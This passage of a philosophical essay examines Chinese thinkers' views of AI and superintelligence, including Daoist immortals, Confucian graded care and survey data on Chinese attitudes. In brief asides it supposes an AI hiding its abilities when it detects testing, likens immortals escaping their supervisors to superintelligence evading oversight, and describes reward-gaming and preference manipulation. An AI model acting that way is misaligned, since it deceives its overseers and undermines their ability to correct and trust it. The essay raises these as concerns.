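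One way to combine them is to say that AI, like everything else, belongs to the whole, but people can develop it in a forced or unforced way. This fits the older sense of *ziran* (naturalness). On that reading, belonging to the whole is not reassuring, because harmful things such as smallpox belong to it too.

### Chenyang Li and graded care

To support her claim that Chinese thinkers are open to AI, Song cites Chenyang Li, a Confucian philosopher who would include AI among the "things" that people ought to value. The "end" in the title of his essay, *The AI Challenge and the End of Humanity*, refers to humans losing their claim to a special essence, not to extinction. Li thinks they will lose it because engineers can reproduce in machines whatever we thought was unique to us. He thinks we should accept this, as we accepted that the earth is not at the centre of the universe.

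Li then applies a formula from the *Mencius*, which tells people to be affectionate towards their parents, to care about people in general, and to value things and use them sparingly. In this system of graded care, what we owe to others depends on their relation to us. Li places AI in the lowest grade, with things. If a machine can make ethically relevant decisions, Li would move it up towards the grade of people, and we would have to care about it as well as value it.

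This scheme has an advantage over ethical theories that give a being either full moral standing or none. Li's example is Kant's ethics, in which every rational being has the same standing. A Confucian can give a sophisticated machine some standing, but less than a human being has, and give a simpler machine even less.

But graded care in this form is about how humans should treat AI, and Song's critics will mostly want to know how AI would treat humans. An AI that adopted graded care might well reserve its affection for copies of itself and treat humans as things to use sparingly. Li avoids this result by adding his own rule that advanced AI must have the benefit of humanity as its primary goal, and that further rules consistent with that goal must regulate what it does. For medical robots, he suggests an overriding principle against causing harm, which he associates with Mencius's humane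 heart. For many other machines, he prefers explicit rules, which he associates with Xunzi.

These goals are reasonable, but they put humans back at the top of the machine's priorities, and somebody still has to work out how to build them into a machine and check that they are there. So Li, one of Song's main examples of openness to AI, relies on a human-centred rule for reassurance about safety.

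### Change, harmony and compassion

In her second argument, about openness to change, Song suggests that people who regard uncertainty as normal will be less frightened of a machine age. The *Yijing* teaches that everything constantly changes, and she quotes the translator Richard Wilhelm's summary of it: "There is no situation without a way out." Confucius had a reputation for doing what suited the moment, Zhuangzi recommended adapting to circumstances, and Buddhists hold that the world we perceive is impermanent.

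This advice doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to look for a way out. It may be good advice for someone who has lost a job or a kingdom, since that person is still there to try something else. The fact that change is normal is also not a reason to accept any particular change, just as a doctor can believe that all bodies are impermanent and still treat the patient.

Her third line of thought is about self-cultivation. All three traditions teach that a good society begins with people who examine and improve themselves, and Song infers that we can't create morally sound AI unless we are ethically reflective ourselves. At the end of her introduction, she proposes compassion and harmony as two foundational values for the age of AI. Compassion means that the stronger or luckier should care for the weaker, and she extends it to all forms of being. She takes her account of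 harmony from Li, who holds that it needs differences and tension between the parties and grows out of continuing adjustment, so it doesn't mean conformity.

Song argues that powerful states and people who control data owe compassion to those without such power. If AI became the stronger party, the duty of compassion would fall mainly on the AI, and the human example would matter only if the AI learned from it. Song believes it would. She says a better humanity would provide "healthy learning data" for AI, and that AI programs exhibit only our own values and levels of consciousness.

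Song's claim is partly right, because developers train AI on what people have written. But "nothing but" is too strong, because systems also learn from the goals and rewards their developers set, and a system trained to win at something may pick up habits that nobody showed it. Even a compassionate team can set a bad goal by mistake. The claim also fits awkwardly with Song's comparison to immortals, since a being that only mirrors us would hardly be a super-being.

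### Are people in China less worried?

Song runs together the claim that Chinese traditions are a cause of the relative calm about AI in China and the claim that these traditions give us good reason to be calm. The two claims need different evidence, and a person can accept either without the other. For example, villagers who grew up beside a volcano that has never erupted may be calm for that reason, even if the volcano is dangerous.

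The explanation depends on Chinese people being unusually calm about AI, and general polls do show a large gap between China and the United States. Qian, in *China’s AI optimism isn’t what it seems*, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index Report, in which more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, against less than 45 percent of Americans. 24ur's *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?*, a Slovenian news report based on CNN's coverage, cites an Ipsos poll from early 2026 in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services excited them, against 33 percent of Americans. In a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of Chinese respondents said that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, against 35 percent of Americans.

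These questions are mostly about AI in general or the products people use now. Someone who likes a phone that translates menus may still be terrified of superintelligence. Surveys of Chinese respondents about very advanced AI are older and smaller, and their results are much less reassuring.

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) is the most relevant survey, based on 1,032 valid questionnaires collected between May and July 2021. It uses "strong AI" to mean AI at or above the human level. Zeng and Sun circulated the questionnaire publicly and through friends on the messaging service WeChat, and 29 percent of respondents worked in AI research or development, so the sample doesn't represent the Chinese public. Of the respondents, 68.41 percent thought strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans, yet 77.13 percent thought people should develop it, and about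 69 percent thought it could live in harmony with humans.

Most of the respondents saw a risk to human existence and wanted to go ahead with strong AI anyway. A defender of Song could say that this attitude reflects a calm tradition, and some respondents said that harmonious coexistence would depend mainly on the human side, which is close to her view about self-cultivation. But when asked about the benefits of strong AI, respondents most often said that it would raise productivity by replacing or enhancing human abilities, an answer that an engineer in any country might give.

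Zeng, Sun and two colleagues ran another online survey in April 2023, days after an open letter called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports that 33 percent of the 566 respondents supported some kind of pause, 31 percent opposed one and 30 percent thought it wouldn't work. Almost 91 percent wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services. Some wrote that they feared enslavement or the destruction of the world.

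A later poll of students at elite Chinese universities fits Song's picture better. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, the students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, as the least likely of the suggested causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. 80 percent also agreed that AI would do society more good than harm. But the low ranking could also mean that the students didn't expect AI to become that powerful. Song herself says that many Chinese philosophers aren't convinced that machines will exceed human intelligence. Their calm would then come from doubts about the technology, and would end if those doubts were proved wrong.

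Among experts, the contrast with the West is weaker still. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how some of China's leading AI thinkers set up their own AI safety organization, and sees this as a sign that concern about AI safety can spread between very different political systems. MIRI, an American institute that has long warned about superintelligence, includes in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) a Chinese warning that AI may cause human extinction in the long term.

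### Rival explanations

The enthusiasm for today's AI still needs explaining, and several explanations don't involve the classics. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites practical benefits in daily life, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. A state agency would be expected to favor the explanation about legal safeguards, but the article doesn't credit China's ancient civilization, which the agency would presumably also have liked to do.

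Several of the alternatives have some evidence behind them:

- **Experience of growth.** In an opinion column, Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, starts from the different economic outlooks and job prospects of young people in the two countries.
- **Trust in government.** 24ur cites an Edelman survey in which 86 percent of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do the right thing, against 39 percent of Americans. An analyst quoted there says that people in China strongly believe the government will step in if something goes badly wrong.
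- **Useful products and official messages.** New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026), a blog post, quotes a *New York Times* article on this. Most leading Chinese models are free to use, officials present AI as a cure for social problems, and censors have removed posts about crashes involving autonomous driving.
- **General optimism.** In a 2025 survey, Tsinghua CISS's *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security*, almost 66 percent of respondents had a positive view of trends in world security, which have little to do with AI.

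Cross-country research also gives some support to the last of these. In *Conditional Values*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 country samples of the World Values Survey. Overall, general optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI, and it was among the leading predictors in every country sample. Older traditions may still matter, because they may affect how people feel about science. But anyone who explains Chinese views by non-anthropocentrism has to show that it adds something to optimism about technology.

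Qian's own explanation gives reason to doubt that "optimism" is the right word, since people who say that AI is beneficial may mean that they can't risk being left behind. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers in China's state sector had lost their jobs, while other people were getting rich on the southern coast. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes the resulting attitude as a fear of missing the "last bus". The original version of Qian's essay, Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, traces this fear through crowds shouting English phrases in stadiums, a rush into programming, and people queuing in 2026 to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw.

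Qian's explanation and Song's argument from openness to change predict much the same behaviour, but Qian traces it to layoffs within living memory and Song to the *Yijing*. Qian's explanation has the advantage of also predicting anxiety, which is widespread. If the *Yijing* has made people comfortable with uncertainty, that comfort doesn't seem to extend much to their work. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites a Tencent survey of more than 3,000 internet users in which nearly 80 percent worried that AI would devalue their professional skills.

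A better test would separate the tradition from recent Chinese history. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had Ipsos survey 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, in January 2026. The survey measured the perceived benefits and risks of AI separately, and one of the risk items was about existential threats to humanity. The paper uses the answers to explain support for military AI, but they could also be used for this test, because people in China and Taiwan share the classical texts but have very different governments and recent histories. If non-anthropocentrism reduces fear of AI, people in both places should be less afraid than Americans with similar incomes and views of science.

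Song herself says that human-centred thinking is still prevalent in rapidly industrializing China, which makes non-anthropocentrism an odd explanation for what most people there think now. In *The East Has A Philosophy For The Future*, Gardels raised the appeal of the old worldview with the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who answered that it "has been lost where it originated". That may be exaggerated, since people can absorb a tradition without studying it. But Song also reports that Confucian scholars seem to be the most alarmed, because AI and robots threaten family relationships and elderly care. If three non-anthropocentric traditions produce such different levels of alarm, something else in them must matter more than their non-anthropocentrism.

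Song's explanation is more convincing as a claim about a few philosophers than about the Chinese public, for whom the evidence is weak. Reading Daoist texts quite plausibly helped Gai Fei imagine superintelligence without horror, and that claim doesn't require polling data.

### The "cultural advantage" argument

A 2025 opinion piece in Asia Times goes further than Song, arguing that China's "Confucian-Daoist substrate" makes it one of the societies best prepared to steer superintelligence. It relies on the American futurist Lawrence Taub, who divided history into ages led in turn by spiritual leaders, warriors, merchants and workers, and then by spiritual leaders again. In Taub's scheme, East Asia brings the age of workers to its peak and perfects the machines that make work unnecessary. The article adds that people who have spent two thousand years asking what a human being is for will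 cope better when their jobs disappear.

Taub's ages are too loosely defined to test, and the polls on job anxiety don't suggest that people in China are looking forward to the end of work. The article quotes a sceptic, the Taub scholar William Kelly, who expects East Asia to face the same spiritual void as the West. On safety, it says that Confucians would ask how to ensure that the machine serves the long-term flourishing of the whole, instead of how to protect individual freedom from it. This changes the machine's goal, but engineers would still have to make the machine pursue it. The article asserts that the machines are not coming to destroy us, but offers no method for achieving that goal.

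### What depends on the tradition

The removal test gives a different result for each of Song's conclusions. Her case for guiding and sometimes suppressing AI holds without the classics, because anyone who values an existing way of life has a reason to restrain a technology that threatens it. Her two values, compassion and harmony, also hold without them. Song herself finds compassion in Schopenhauer and harmony in Heraclitus, and a reader who knows only those two philosophers could accept her proposals. Her advice to become better people so that AI learns from a better example depends on how AI training works, which researchers can investigate without taking a view on heaven.

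Her argument about status does depend on the classical premise that humans are one part of a larger order, or something very like it. Without it, the arrival of a more capable being looks like a demotion again. This premise is the tradition's most useful contribution to her case, and it may matter to many people, since much of the distress about AI concerns what humans will have left to be proud of.

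The claim that there is no need to panic about existential risk fails the test in an unusual way, because it doesn't follow even with the premise left in. Someone could agree with everything Song says about the place of humans in the cosmos and still think a particular AI is likely to kill them. To change that person's mind, Song would need evidence about the AI.

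## Gai Fei: superintelligence as a new kind of Daoist immortal

Song's comparison between AI and the immortals comes from Gai Fei, who wrote the chapter "When Artificial Intelligence Meets Daoism" in the Berggruen Institute's English volume. Gai has taught Chinese philosophy at Yunnan University, and she researches Daoist esoteric practices and belief in celestial beings as well as the *Zhuangzi*. Her argument relies less on Laozi and Zhuangzi than on Daoist religion, whose followers have tried to become superhuman for about two thousand years.

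### Immortals and their ranks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Daoism* (2016) questions the division scholars often make between a Daoist "philosophy", found in the classical books, and a later "religion" of priests, gods and elixirs. Premodern Chinese had no words for "philosophy" or "religion", and Daoists used *daojia* (lineage of the Way) and *daojiao* (teachings of the Way) almost interchangeably. By the second century CE, some Daoists worshipped Laozi himself as a god. According to tradition, he appeared to Zhang Daoling in 142 and made a covenant with him, from which the first large Daoist religious community, the Way of the Celestial Masters, grew. Since the religious schools trace themselves back to the *Daodejing*, Gai can't set aside that book's objections to forcing things.

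An immortal, or *xian*, is a person who has passed beyond the limits of ordinary human life. A few are born immortal, but most become so through practice. Their biographers credit them with ageless bodies and the power to heal, predict the future, turn into other creatures, and control people, animals and objects. They are not gods, though the highest among them ascend to heaven and may serve as officials in its bureaucracy.

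A later Daoist scheme, listed on the dictionary site Zdic, divides immortals into five ranks: ghost, human, earth, spirit and celestial. Purple Cloud Institute's *The Five Ranks of Immortals*, notes on a temple abbot's lectures, puts Peng Zu, who supposedly lived for 800 years, among the human immortals.

A lower route to immortality was "release from the corpse". The adept feigned death, left a sword, a staff or a pair of sandals in place of a body, and returned to live in a perfected body, usually on a mountain. In *The Sword Scripture and Belief in Release from the Corpse*, Han Jishao (2018) quotes a text from about 500 CE that counts leaving in daylight as a higher release and leaving at midnight as a lower one. In the same text, someone who leaves at dawn or dusk becomes an official of the underworld.

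### Changing the body by technique

Ge Hong (283–343), an aristocrat from the lower Yangzi region, described the methods of his day in the *Baopuzi*, which he finished around 320. Golden Elixir's *Ge Hong (Baopu zi)* explains that he ranked the "coarse and rustic practitioners" of healing, divination and magic lowest, and alchemy and meditation highest. In his view, herbs could cure illness and lengthen life, but only an elixir could make someone immortal. In the meditation he described, the adept pictured the unity of the cosmos as a god moving between the belly, the heart and the head.

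In one early tradition of external alchemy, the alchemist first went into retreat and purified himself. He protected the site with talismans, lit the fire on a favourable day with a prayer to the deified Laozi, and heated minerals and metals in a sealed vessel. The vessel represented the cosmos before anything had taken shape, and the ingredients were supposed to return to that formless state and release the essence from which the world had grown. Whoever swallowed the result would gain immortality and a place in the celestial bureaucracy.

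In the most common form of internal alchemy, which developed from about the eighth century, the adept refined his own essence, breath and spirit. Texts often describe the result as an embryo, a new self growing inside the old one.

Both forms of alchemy treat the human being as something technique can remake, which helps explain why they interest people who think about technology. In an excerpt from the collection *Machine Decision Is Not Final* (Big Think, 2025), Gai points out that some alchemists gave up plant foods for crystals and metals because they wanted metallic bodies. The excerpt calls this "proto-cyborgian" and assigns it to internal alchemy, although minerals and metals belong mainly to the external kind. The precedent is not encouraging, because the alchemists' main ingredients included lead and cinnabar, an ore of mercury, and both are poisonous. Followers who believed in feigned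 death could also have mistaken a fatal dose for a success.

The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen connected immortals with computers before Gai did. In a 1996 letter quoted in *Reimagining Daoist Alchemy, Decolonizing Transhumanism* (Ni 2020), he expected humans and computers to merge into superhumans able to sense things on the cosmic and atomic scales, and wrote, "They are the immortals". Qian's immortals are humans who have joined with machines, whereas Gai thinks the machine itself might be an immortal.

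### What Gai claims

As Song summarises the chapter, Gai holds that superintelligence is "born directly from humans' pursuit of transcendence and infinity", a pursuit she identifies with that of dao. On this view, people build such machines for much the same reason that people once practised alchemy. She believes that a superintelligence, as a higher "species", could help humans transcend sooner, whether or not it was conscious.

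Gai suggests that if a superintelligence appears, Daoists may have to add a class of "Digital Celestials" to their pedigree of celestial beings. Song says that Gai wonders about this "somewhat quixotically", so it is speculation. Gai also doubts that it would be productive to try to give a superintelligence human values, because we know so little about how consciousness arises in people or machines, or about how these machines will develop. She thinks humans could instead learn from AI in their own search for immortality.

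Gai also distinguished *weiqiao*, practising skill, from *weidao*, practising the Way, at an online workshop in August 2020, according to the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives*. Someone who uses AI to raise productivity or live more comfortably is practising skill, while someone who reaches harmony with it is practising the Way. Skill still has value in this scheme because people reach the Way through techniques.

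This distinction is hard to reconcile with the hope that AI will bring transcendence sooner. If a machine designed a drug that stops ageing, a patient who took it would benefit from a great deal of skill without practising anything. In external alchemy, the adept also swallowed an elixir, but only after retreat, purification and ritual. If the Way lies in that discipline, a machine that removes the need for it extends the patient's life but doesn't lead them to the Way.

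Gai also contrasted Western and Chinese supernatural beings. In the West they are often dark, frightening and unwilling to communicate, she said, while in China they are often benign, deal regularly with people and may bless those who treat them well. Humans can also eventually become deities, so no fixed barrier separates the two. The workshop report infers that people with this background are less likely to see a superhuman AI as a competitor and could live in harmony with it.

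### Whether immortals are good

Gai's contrast is too neat. Christians pray to angels and to saints, who, like the immortals, were once human. Chinese religion also has many harmful spirits. Exorcists blamed demons for illness, and communities still hold rituals to appease "plague spirits". Ge Hong valued elixirs partly because they drove noxious spirits away. So even if AI resembles a supernatural being, people still have to find out whether it resembles a helpful or a harmful one.

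Immortals have a better reputation than spirits in general, and the tradition offers some reasons to trust them, mainly their moral training. Ni describes cultivation as a combination of "medicinal, meditative, and moral practices", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daoists regard ethics as the foundation of all self-cultivation. In a study of the *Baopuzi*, Hu Yuzhen (2016) similarly reads Ge Hong's immortals as having both broken through the limits of the body and perfected their moral character.

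The tradition also has a system of supervision. Parasites called the "three corpses" live in the head, chest and legs and periodically report a person's misdeeds to Heaven, which shortens the person's life. The Celestial Masters kept registers that gave each member a rank and listed the spirits under the member's command, which increased in number with age. An immortal who reaches heaven as an officer still has gods above him.

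But these safeguards are patchy. The *Dongxian zhuan*, a collection of immortals' lives from before the Tang dynasty, mentions virtue in only one of its first eleven entries. That entry describes Mao Meng as compassionate and says he did good deeds in secret, but a modern editor added even that passage from a fuller version in another collection. The other immortals ascend through elixirs, talismans and other techniques, and one learns to make himself invisible. The compiler didn't think an immortal's life had to mention goodness, but most of the entries are only a line or two long, so the omission doesn't mean that these immortals were wicked.

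Adepts also found ways around the supervision. Those released from the corpse changed their names so that the underworld officials in charge of the registers of life and death couldn't find them. Many gave up grain to starve the three corpses, which rid them of these informants and the diseases they caused. Daoist texts never call release from the corpse illicit, and they rank it lower only because its results are temporary. Still, an agent that changes its identity to escape the officials responsible for it is close to what people fear from a superintelligence.

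Some superhumans in modern Chinese fantasy behave badly. Ni discusses *Xiuzhen 40K*, a novel ten million Chinese characters long, in which the cultivators who have advanced furthest towards immortality govern a galactic empire. They live off the labour of lower-ranking cultivators, colonized aliens and people who can't cultivate at all.

### A superintelligence without a past

Most immortals were once human. They had parents, fell ill and depended on other people, and in the better stories they became good before they became powerful. A trained AI has no such history. Training and cultivation both involve long, repeated refinement, but an adept works on himself, whereas developers adjust an AI for their own purposes, which makes its position closer to that of the ore an alchemist refines.

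Developers can copy some of the Daoist safeguards by training a system to behave well, monitoring it for misconduct and giving it powerful tools in stages, much as the Celestial Masters granted access to spirits. However, the final supervisor in the Daoist cosmos is Heaven, which is stronger than the beings it supervises and can cut their lives short. People supervising a superintelligence would be weaker than the system they supervised. A fault in its character would therefore matter more than a fault in an immortal's, and people would have a stronger reason to get its values right before it became powerful.

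Gai's doubt about instilling values, by contrast, departs from her own tradition, which puts ethics at the foundation, and her reason for it is weak. A trainer can shape an animal's behaviour without a theory of animal consciousness, and developers can do something similar with AI. If we don't know how such machines will develop, that is a reason to slow down, not to leave their values alone. She may mean that a mind far beyond ours would discard whatever values we gave it. That is a serious worry, but it is an argument against building such a mind at all.

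### Two replies for Gai

A defender can deny that a super-being needs a human past. Miyamoto studied immortals and related beings in early Chinese books and found that books up to the Han dynasty used *shenxian* as a general word for both *xianren* (immortals) and *shenren* (divine persons). The divine persons often look inhuman, have no recorded birthplace, and never turn out to have been human. So early writers had a category for superhuman beings that didn't start out as people, and a Digital Celestial could belong to it.

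Ge Hong's view of matter also leaves some room for a being made of metal and silicon. *The Metaphysics and the Ideas of Immortality in the Inner Chapter of Gehong's Baopuzi* explains that for him everything consists of qi, which can transform. The article adds that he thought fate decided who could become immortal, which it regards as a gap in his system.

This reply deals with the classification problem but makes the safety problem worse, because beings that were never human never went through the moral training that gave people a reason to trust immortals.

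The other reply compares AI with the elixir instead of the immortal. Skilled people make both AI and elixirs from minerals and metals. An elixir has no virtue or history, but it doesn't need them because the person who takes it does the cultivating. This reading fits Gai's remark that AI could help us whether or not it is conscious, and the scholar Livia Kohn's view, which Ni reports, that Daoism is primarily a tradition of techniques rather than ethical teachings. The comparison works well for a system that searches for medicines, but it doesn't extend to a superintelligence with its own aims, because an elixir does nothing until someone takes it.

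### What remains without the immortals

Gai's claim about Digital Celestials depends on the Daoist tradition more than Gai's other claims do. It proposes a place for superintelligence in a Daoist classification of celestials, so it has no content without that classification. The claim also doesn't establish how such a being would act, so a Daoist who accepted it still wouldn't know whether to venerate a superintelligence or guard against it.

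The hope for harmonious coexistence also depends on its premise about benign supernatural beings. Even if that premise is true, the conclusion follows only if AI resembles those beings rather than the plague spirits, and no religious text can establish whether it does.

Her other claims mostly hold without Daoist premises. A biologist with no interest in immortals can hope that AI will lengthen human life. In *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas*, Yang Qingfeng (2026) suggests that superintelligence might resolve deep problems about existence, and he summarises his case without any Daoist premise. The doubt about instilling values rests on our ignorance about consciousness, which people of any religion share.

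The claim about where superintelligence comes from has two parts. Song says that all the contributors to her book recognised curiosity, the drive for profit and a yearning for immortality behind the new technologies, and these motives could produce a superintelligence whether or not there is a dao. The second part, which treats the yearning for immortality as "the pursuit of Dao", does depend on Daoist tradition, and it makes a business project look like a spiritual one. The Big Think excerpt warns that claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can easily serve commercial and geopolitical interests.

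## Robin Wang and other Daoist philosophers: naturalness as a standard AI may fail

Gai Fei drew on Daoist religion to welcome superintelligence, but philosophers who start from the classics Laozi and Zhuangzi are usually more critical of AI. They ask whether a machine can have the spontaneity praised in both books, and what happens to people who rely on machines that lack it.

### Robin Wang's four marks

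Robin Wang teaches philosophy at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles and wrote *Can a Machine Flow Like Dao?* (2021), a chapter in the Berggruen Institute's English volume. She specializes in yin and yang, the complementary pair that Chinese thinkers used to explain change. The reading list for her interview on the History of Philosophy podcast, *39. Robin Wang on Yin-Yang Thinking*, includes her 2012 book on the subject and an earlier essay, "Yinyang: The Art of Emergence".

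Wang calls human-like intelligence "yinyang intelligence" and gives it four marks:

- Relationships vary in how far they integrate the things they connect.
- Order emerges as things interact, instead of following a plan laid down beforehand.
- Change is constant.
- The future is not fully predictable.

A conversation between old friends has all four: the friends are closely attuned, neither wrote an agenda, each remark changes what the other will say, and they don't know where the conversation will end up. A ticket machine has none of them. Song concluded that AI was still a long way from human-like intelligence by these standards.

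In her chapter, Wang also judges AI by whether it brings people closer to dao, because Daoists see union with dao as the goal of a human life. Technology meets this standard if it furthers our oneness with ourselves, other people, nature and the cosmos, and fails if it estranges us from the natural world or ends up "pushing us far from our inborn nature".

A technology can meet the criterion without having the four marks. A hearing aid has little yinyang intelligence, but it may bring a grandmother back into the conversation at dinner. A brilliant and spontaneous machine could fail the criterion if the whole family ended up talking to it instead of to her. So failing all four marks is not a reason to reject AI. The ethical judgment depends on the criterion, which is hard to apply because Daoists disagree about what brings people closer to dao. Gai, in the same volume, thought that superintelligence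 might help people get there faster.

### The marks and the systems of 2026

The marks separate humans from machines less well in 2026 than they seemed to in 2021. Emergent order is the clearest case. D'Ambrosio (2025), in *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises*, explains that image recognition improved greatly once programmers stopped trying to define cats and dogs and instead gave their programs huge numbers of labelled pictures, from which the programs derived their own patterns. Language models acquire most of their abilities in a similar way. Wang could reply that people still fix the target in advance, such as the right label or the next word. They do, but evolution and upbringing also give humans many of their aims.

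AI also meets the criterion of unpredictability. Developers can't say exactly why a model produced one word rather than another. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, often run into unforeseen errors and try another approach.

Whether AI is integrated depends on what Wang means by integration. In the abstract of her chapter, she describes AI as "woven into the fabric of everyday living", so it is already integrated in a social sense. If she means the way the parts of a living body keep one another alive, AI is not yet integrated, because giving bad advice about food, for example, doesn't make a model go hungry.

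Humans most clearly surpass AI in constant change. Developers usually fix a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, before they release it. The model can take in new material during a task, and some agents keep notes for later, but a day's work doesn't change the model's parameters the way it changes a person. This difference may not last, because developers could let a system keep learning after release.

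The marks are not enough to pick out human-like intelligence, because a storm has all of them. Its parts are closely connected, its shape emerges without a plan, it never stops changing, and forecasters can't predict it far ahead. A powerful AI that passed Wang's test would keep changing in ways nobody could predict, which would make it harder to live with than one that failed.

### Bright machines and dim humans

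In April 2026, Wang distinguished humans from AI in a different way. *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human* (2026) takes its theme from chapter 41 of the *Daodejing*, which says that the bright Way appears dim. Wang argues that engineers design AI to maximise clarity by reducing uncertainty and removing ambiguity, whereas humans can also hold back. They can pause before they reach a conclusion, leave a meaning open, or notice that an explanation would spoil what it explains. She calls this "dim knowing" and says it differs from ignorance because the person chooses it, while machines "cannot choose to dim themselves".

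Many people will recognise what she describes from moments such as a daughter asking her dying father whether he is afraid. After a long silence he says something about the garden, which might be better than a full and accurate answer.

The classical line only partly supports this idea. Chapter 41 opens with three grades of student, the lowest of whom laughs out loud on hearing of the Way. This suggests that the Way appears dim because some observers see badly. Wang's further inference that people can dim their own knowledge is attractive, but it goes beyond the text.

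Her claim about machines is also too strong. A language model can say that it doesn't know, decline to answer, or write a poem with an open meaning, and developers train models to do some of these things. Wang may think that trained restraint isn't a real choice. In that case, the difference between humans and machines is choice rather than dimness, and she doesn't explain in her short essay why a machine couldn't choose.

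We might not want an AI to withhold knowledge. A system that detected its developers were testing it, for example, could hide its abilities. We can often tell tact from deceit in people because we know something of their motives, but we may not be able to do so with a machine. The quality that Wang admires in humans could therefore be dangerous in an AI.

Xie (2026), in *Alternative AI Philosophy*, draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same Daoist theme. Xie, who writes about education, notes that even developers can't fully explain what happens inside an AI system, and Daoists say that dao also escapes analysis. Xie therefore suggests that we accept the limits of our understanding and keep some reverence for what we can't fully know, instead of trying to make everything transparent. Xie also sees "a striking resemblance" between dao's endless change and the present state of AI development.

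So Wang finds AI too clear, while Xie finds it obscure in a way that Daoists are well placed to accept. They are partly talking about different things, since a model can produce clear answers by a process that nobody understands. But Xie's analogy between AI and Dao is a poor guide to action. Dao can't be analyzed because it comes before all distinctions, whereas a model is hard to analyze because it has an enormous number of parameters and researchers haven't yet worked out what most of them do. Xie mentions that the public schools of Washington, D.C., have used an AI-powered tool to identify and remove ineffective teachers. A teacher who lost her job that way would deserve an explanation, which reverence for the unknown wouldn't give her.

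### Patterns, prediction and control

Paul D'Ambrosio, an American philosopher at East China Normal University in Shanghai, gives the most detailed Daoist criticism of AI. He writes, however, that the *Daodejing* and the *Zhuangzi* "have absolutely nothing to say about AI", and he offers only what he has learned from them about how to reflect on the world.

He begins with how algorithms make predictions. Someone who has watched *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and *Madame Bovary* on Netflix may get a recommendation for *Emma*. The program recommends it only because people who watched the first two films often watched the third, though we tend to assume it has detected a taste for period romance. It predicts that the viewer will click on *Emma* once it is on the screen, not that they would have found it alone, so the recommendation helps to make the prediction come true.

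The same loop does more damage in policing. D'Ambrosio draws on Sarah Brayne's research on how past police work determines where crime data come from. A program trained on those data sends officers back to the same streets, where they look for crime and find it. This repeats old biases and makes them seem mathematically justified.

D'Ambrosio contrasts this with a Daoist attitude. Daoists also believe the world has patterns people can follow, but they treat them as loose guides and don't expect to know or control very much. A ruler who insists on a particular result often gets the opposite, and D'Ambrosio quotes the part of chapter 57 in which more prohibitions make the people poorer and more conspicuous laws produce more robbers.

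D'Ambrosio anticipates the objection that the sage is predicting too, and that his wuwei looks like a technique of control. He answers that the prediction is paradoxical, because the sage expects things to go well only if he doesn't aim at anything specific. This answer is weak, because Chapter 57 of the *Daodejing* firmly links policies to their consequences. D'Ambrosio also grants in a note that readers can take much of the book as strategic advice, as the *Hanfeizi*, an ancient book on statecraft, did. Laozi therefore differs from a technology company only in degree. He claims to foresee much less, and he is more prepared to find that his interference has backfired.

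### Can a machine learn human values?

D'Ambrosio then extends the argument to ethics. According to chapter 2 of the *Daodejing*, once everyone knows the good as good, there is already the not-good. In chapter 18, humaneness and duty appear only after people have abandoned the great Way. D'Ambrosio concludes from this that every moral theory picks out a few features of a situation and ignores the rest. Consequentialists, for example, look at results, while deontologists look at duty and leave results aside. An algorithm's goal also determines in advance what counts, because the algorithm gives weight to whatever serves that goal. In this sense, he says, "AI itself is an ethic". Developers who want to add honesty or privacy must first express it mathematically, and he thinks it loses much of its meaning in the process.

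D'Ambrosio illustrates the problem with a story from the economist Joshua Gans, who gave his daughter a sweet each time she helped her little brother use the toilet. She worked out that she would get more sweets if she made him drink more water. The writer Brian Christian proposed taking away enough sweets to cancel her gain, which D'Ambrosio sees as patching one mechanism with another. Parents who teach a child to say "thank you", by contrast, hope the child will become grateful and show it in situations nobody has rehearsed.

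A superintelligence could exploit a badly chosen goal far more thoroughly than a small girl can. D'Ambrosio considers a solution proposed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. D'Ambrosio points out that some preferences are bad and that people's preferences conflict. He adds that such a machine would still see people in a mathematical and mechanistic way.

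The objection about mathematics proves less than he thinks. A digital recording consists of numbers, yet the song can still be sad. How a system works inside doesn't determine what it can represent, and recent language models handle ambiguous remarks much better than the rigid classifiers he describes. *AI Ethics Beyond the Anglo-Analytic Approach*, which also draws on classical Chinese philosophy, is more hopeful and argues that people can program and use AI without reducing the complexity and conflict in the world.

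D'Ambrosio's Netflix example supplies a better objection to Russell's design, though he doesn't use it that way. A machine that learns what people want by watching them can also change what they want. It might then satisfy everyone by leading them to prefer whatever is easiest to provide.

Despite his doubts, D'Ambrosio ends by amending Russell's design rather than rejecting it. He suggests that a machine could enhance the realisation of human preferences without trying to maximise it, and could remain uncertain about those preferences instead of only starting out uncertain. The second change would help with safety, because a machine that remains uncertain about what people want always has a reason to ask them. But engineers would probably represent that uncertainty as a set of probabilities, which is the approach he criticises. They would also need to limit it, since a household robot shouldn't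 be uncertain about whether a family objects to a fire in the kitchen.

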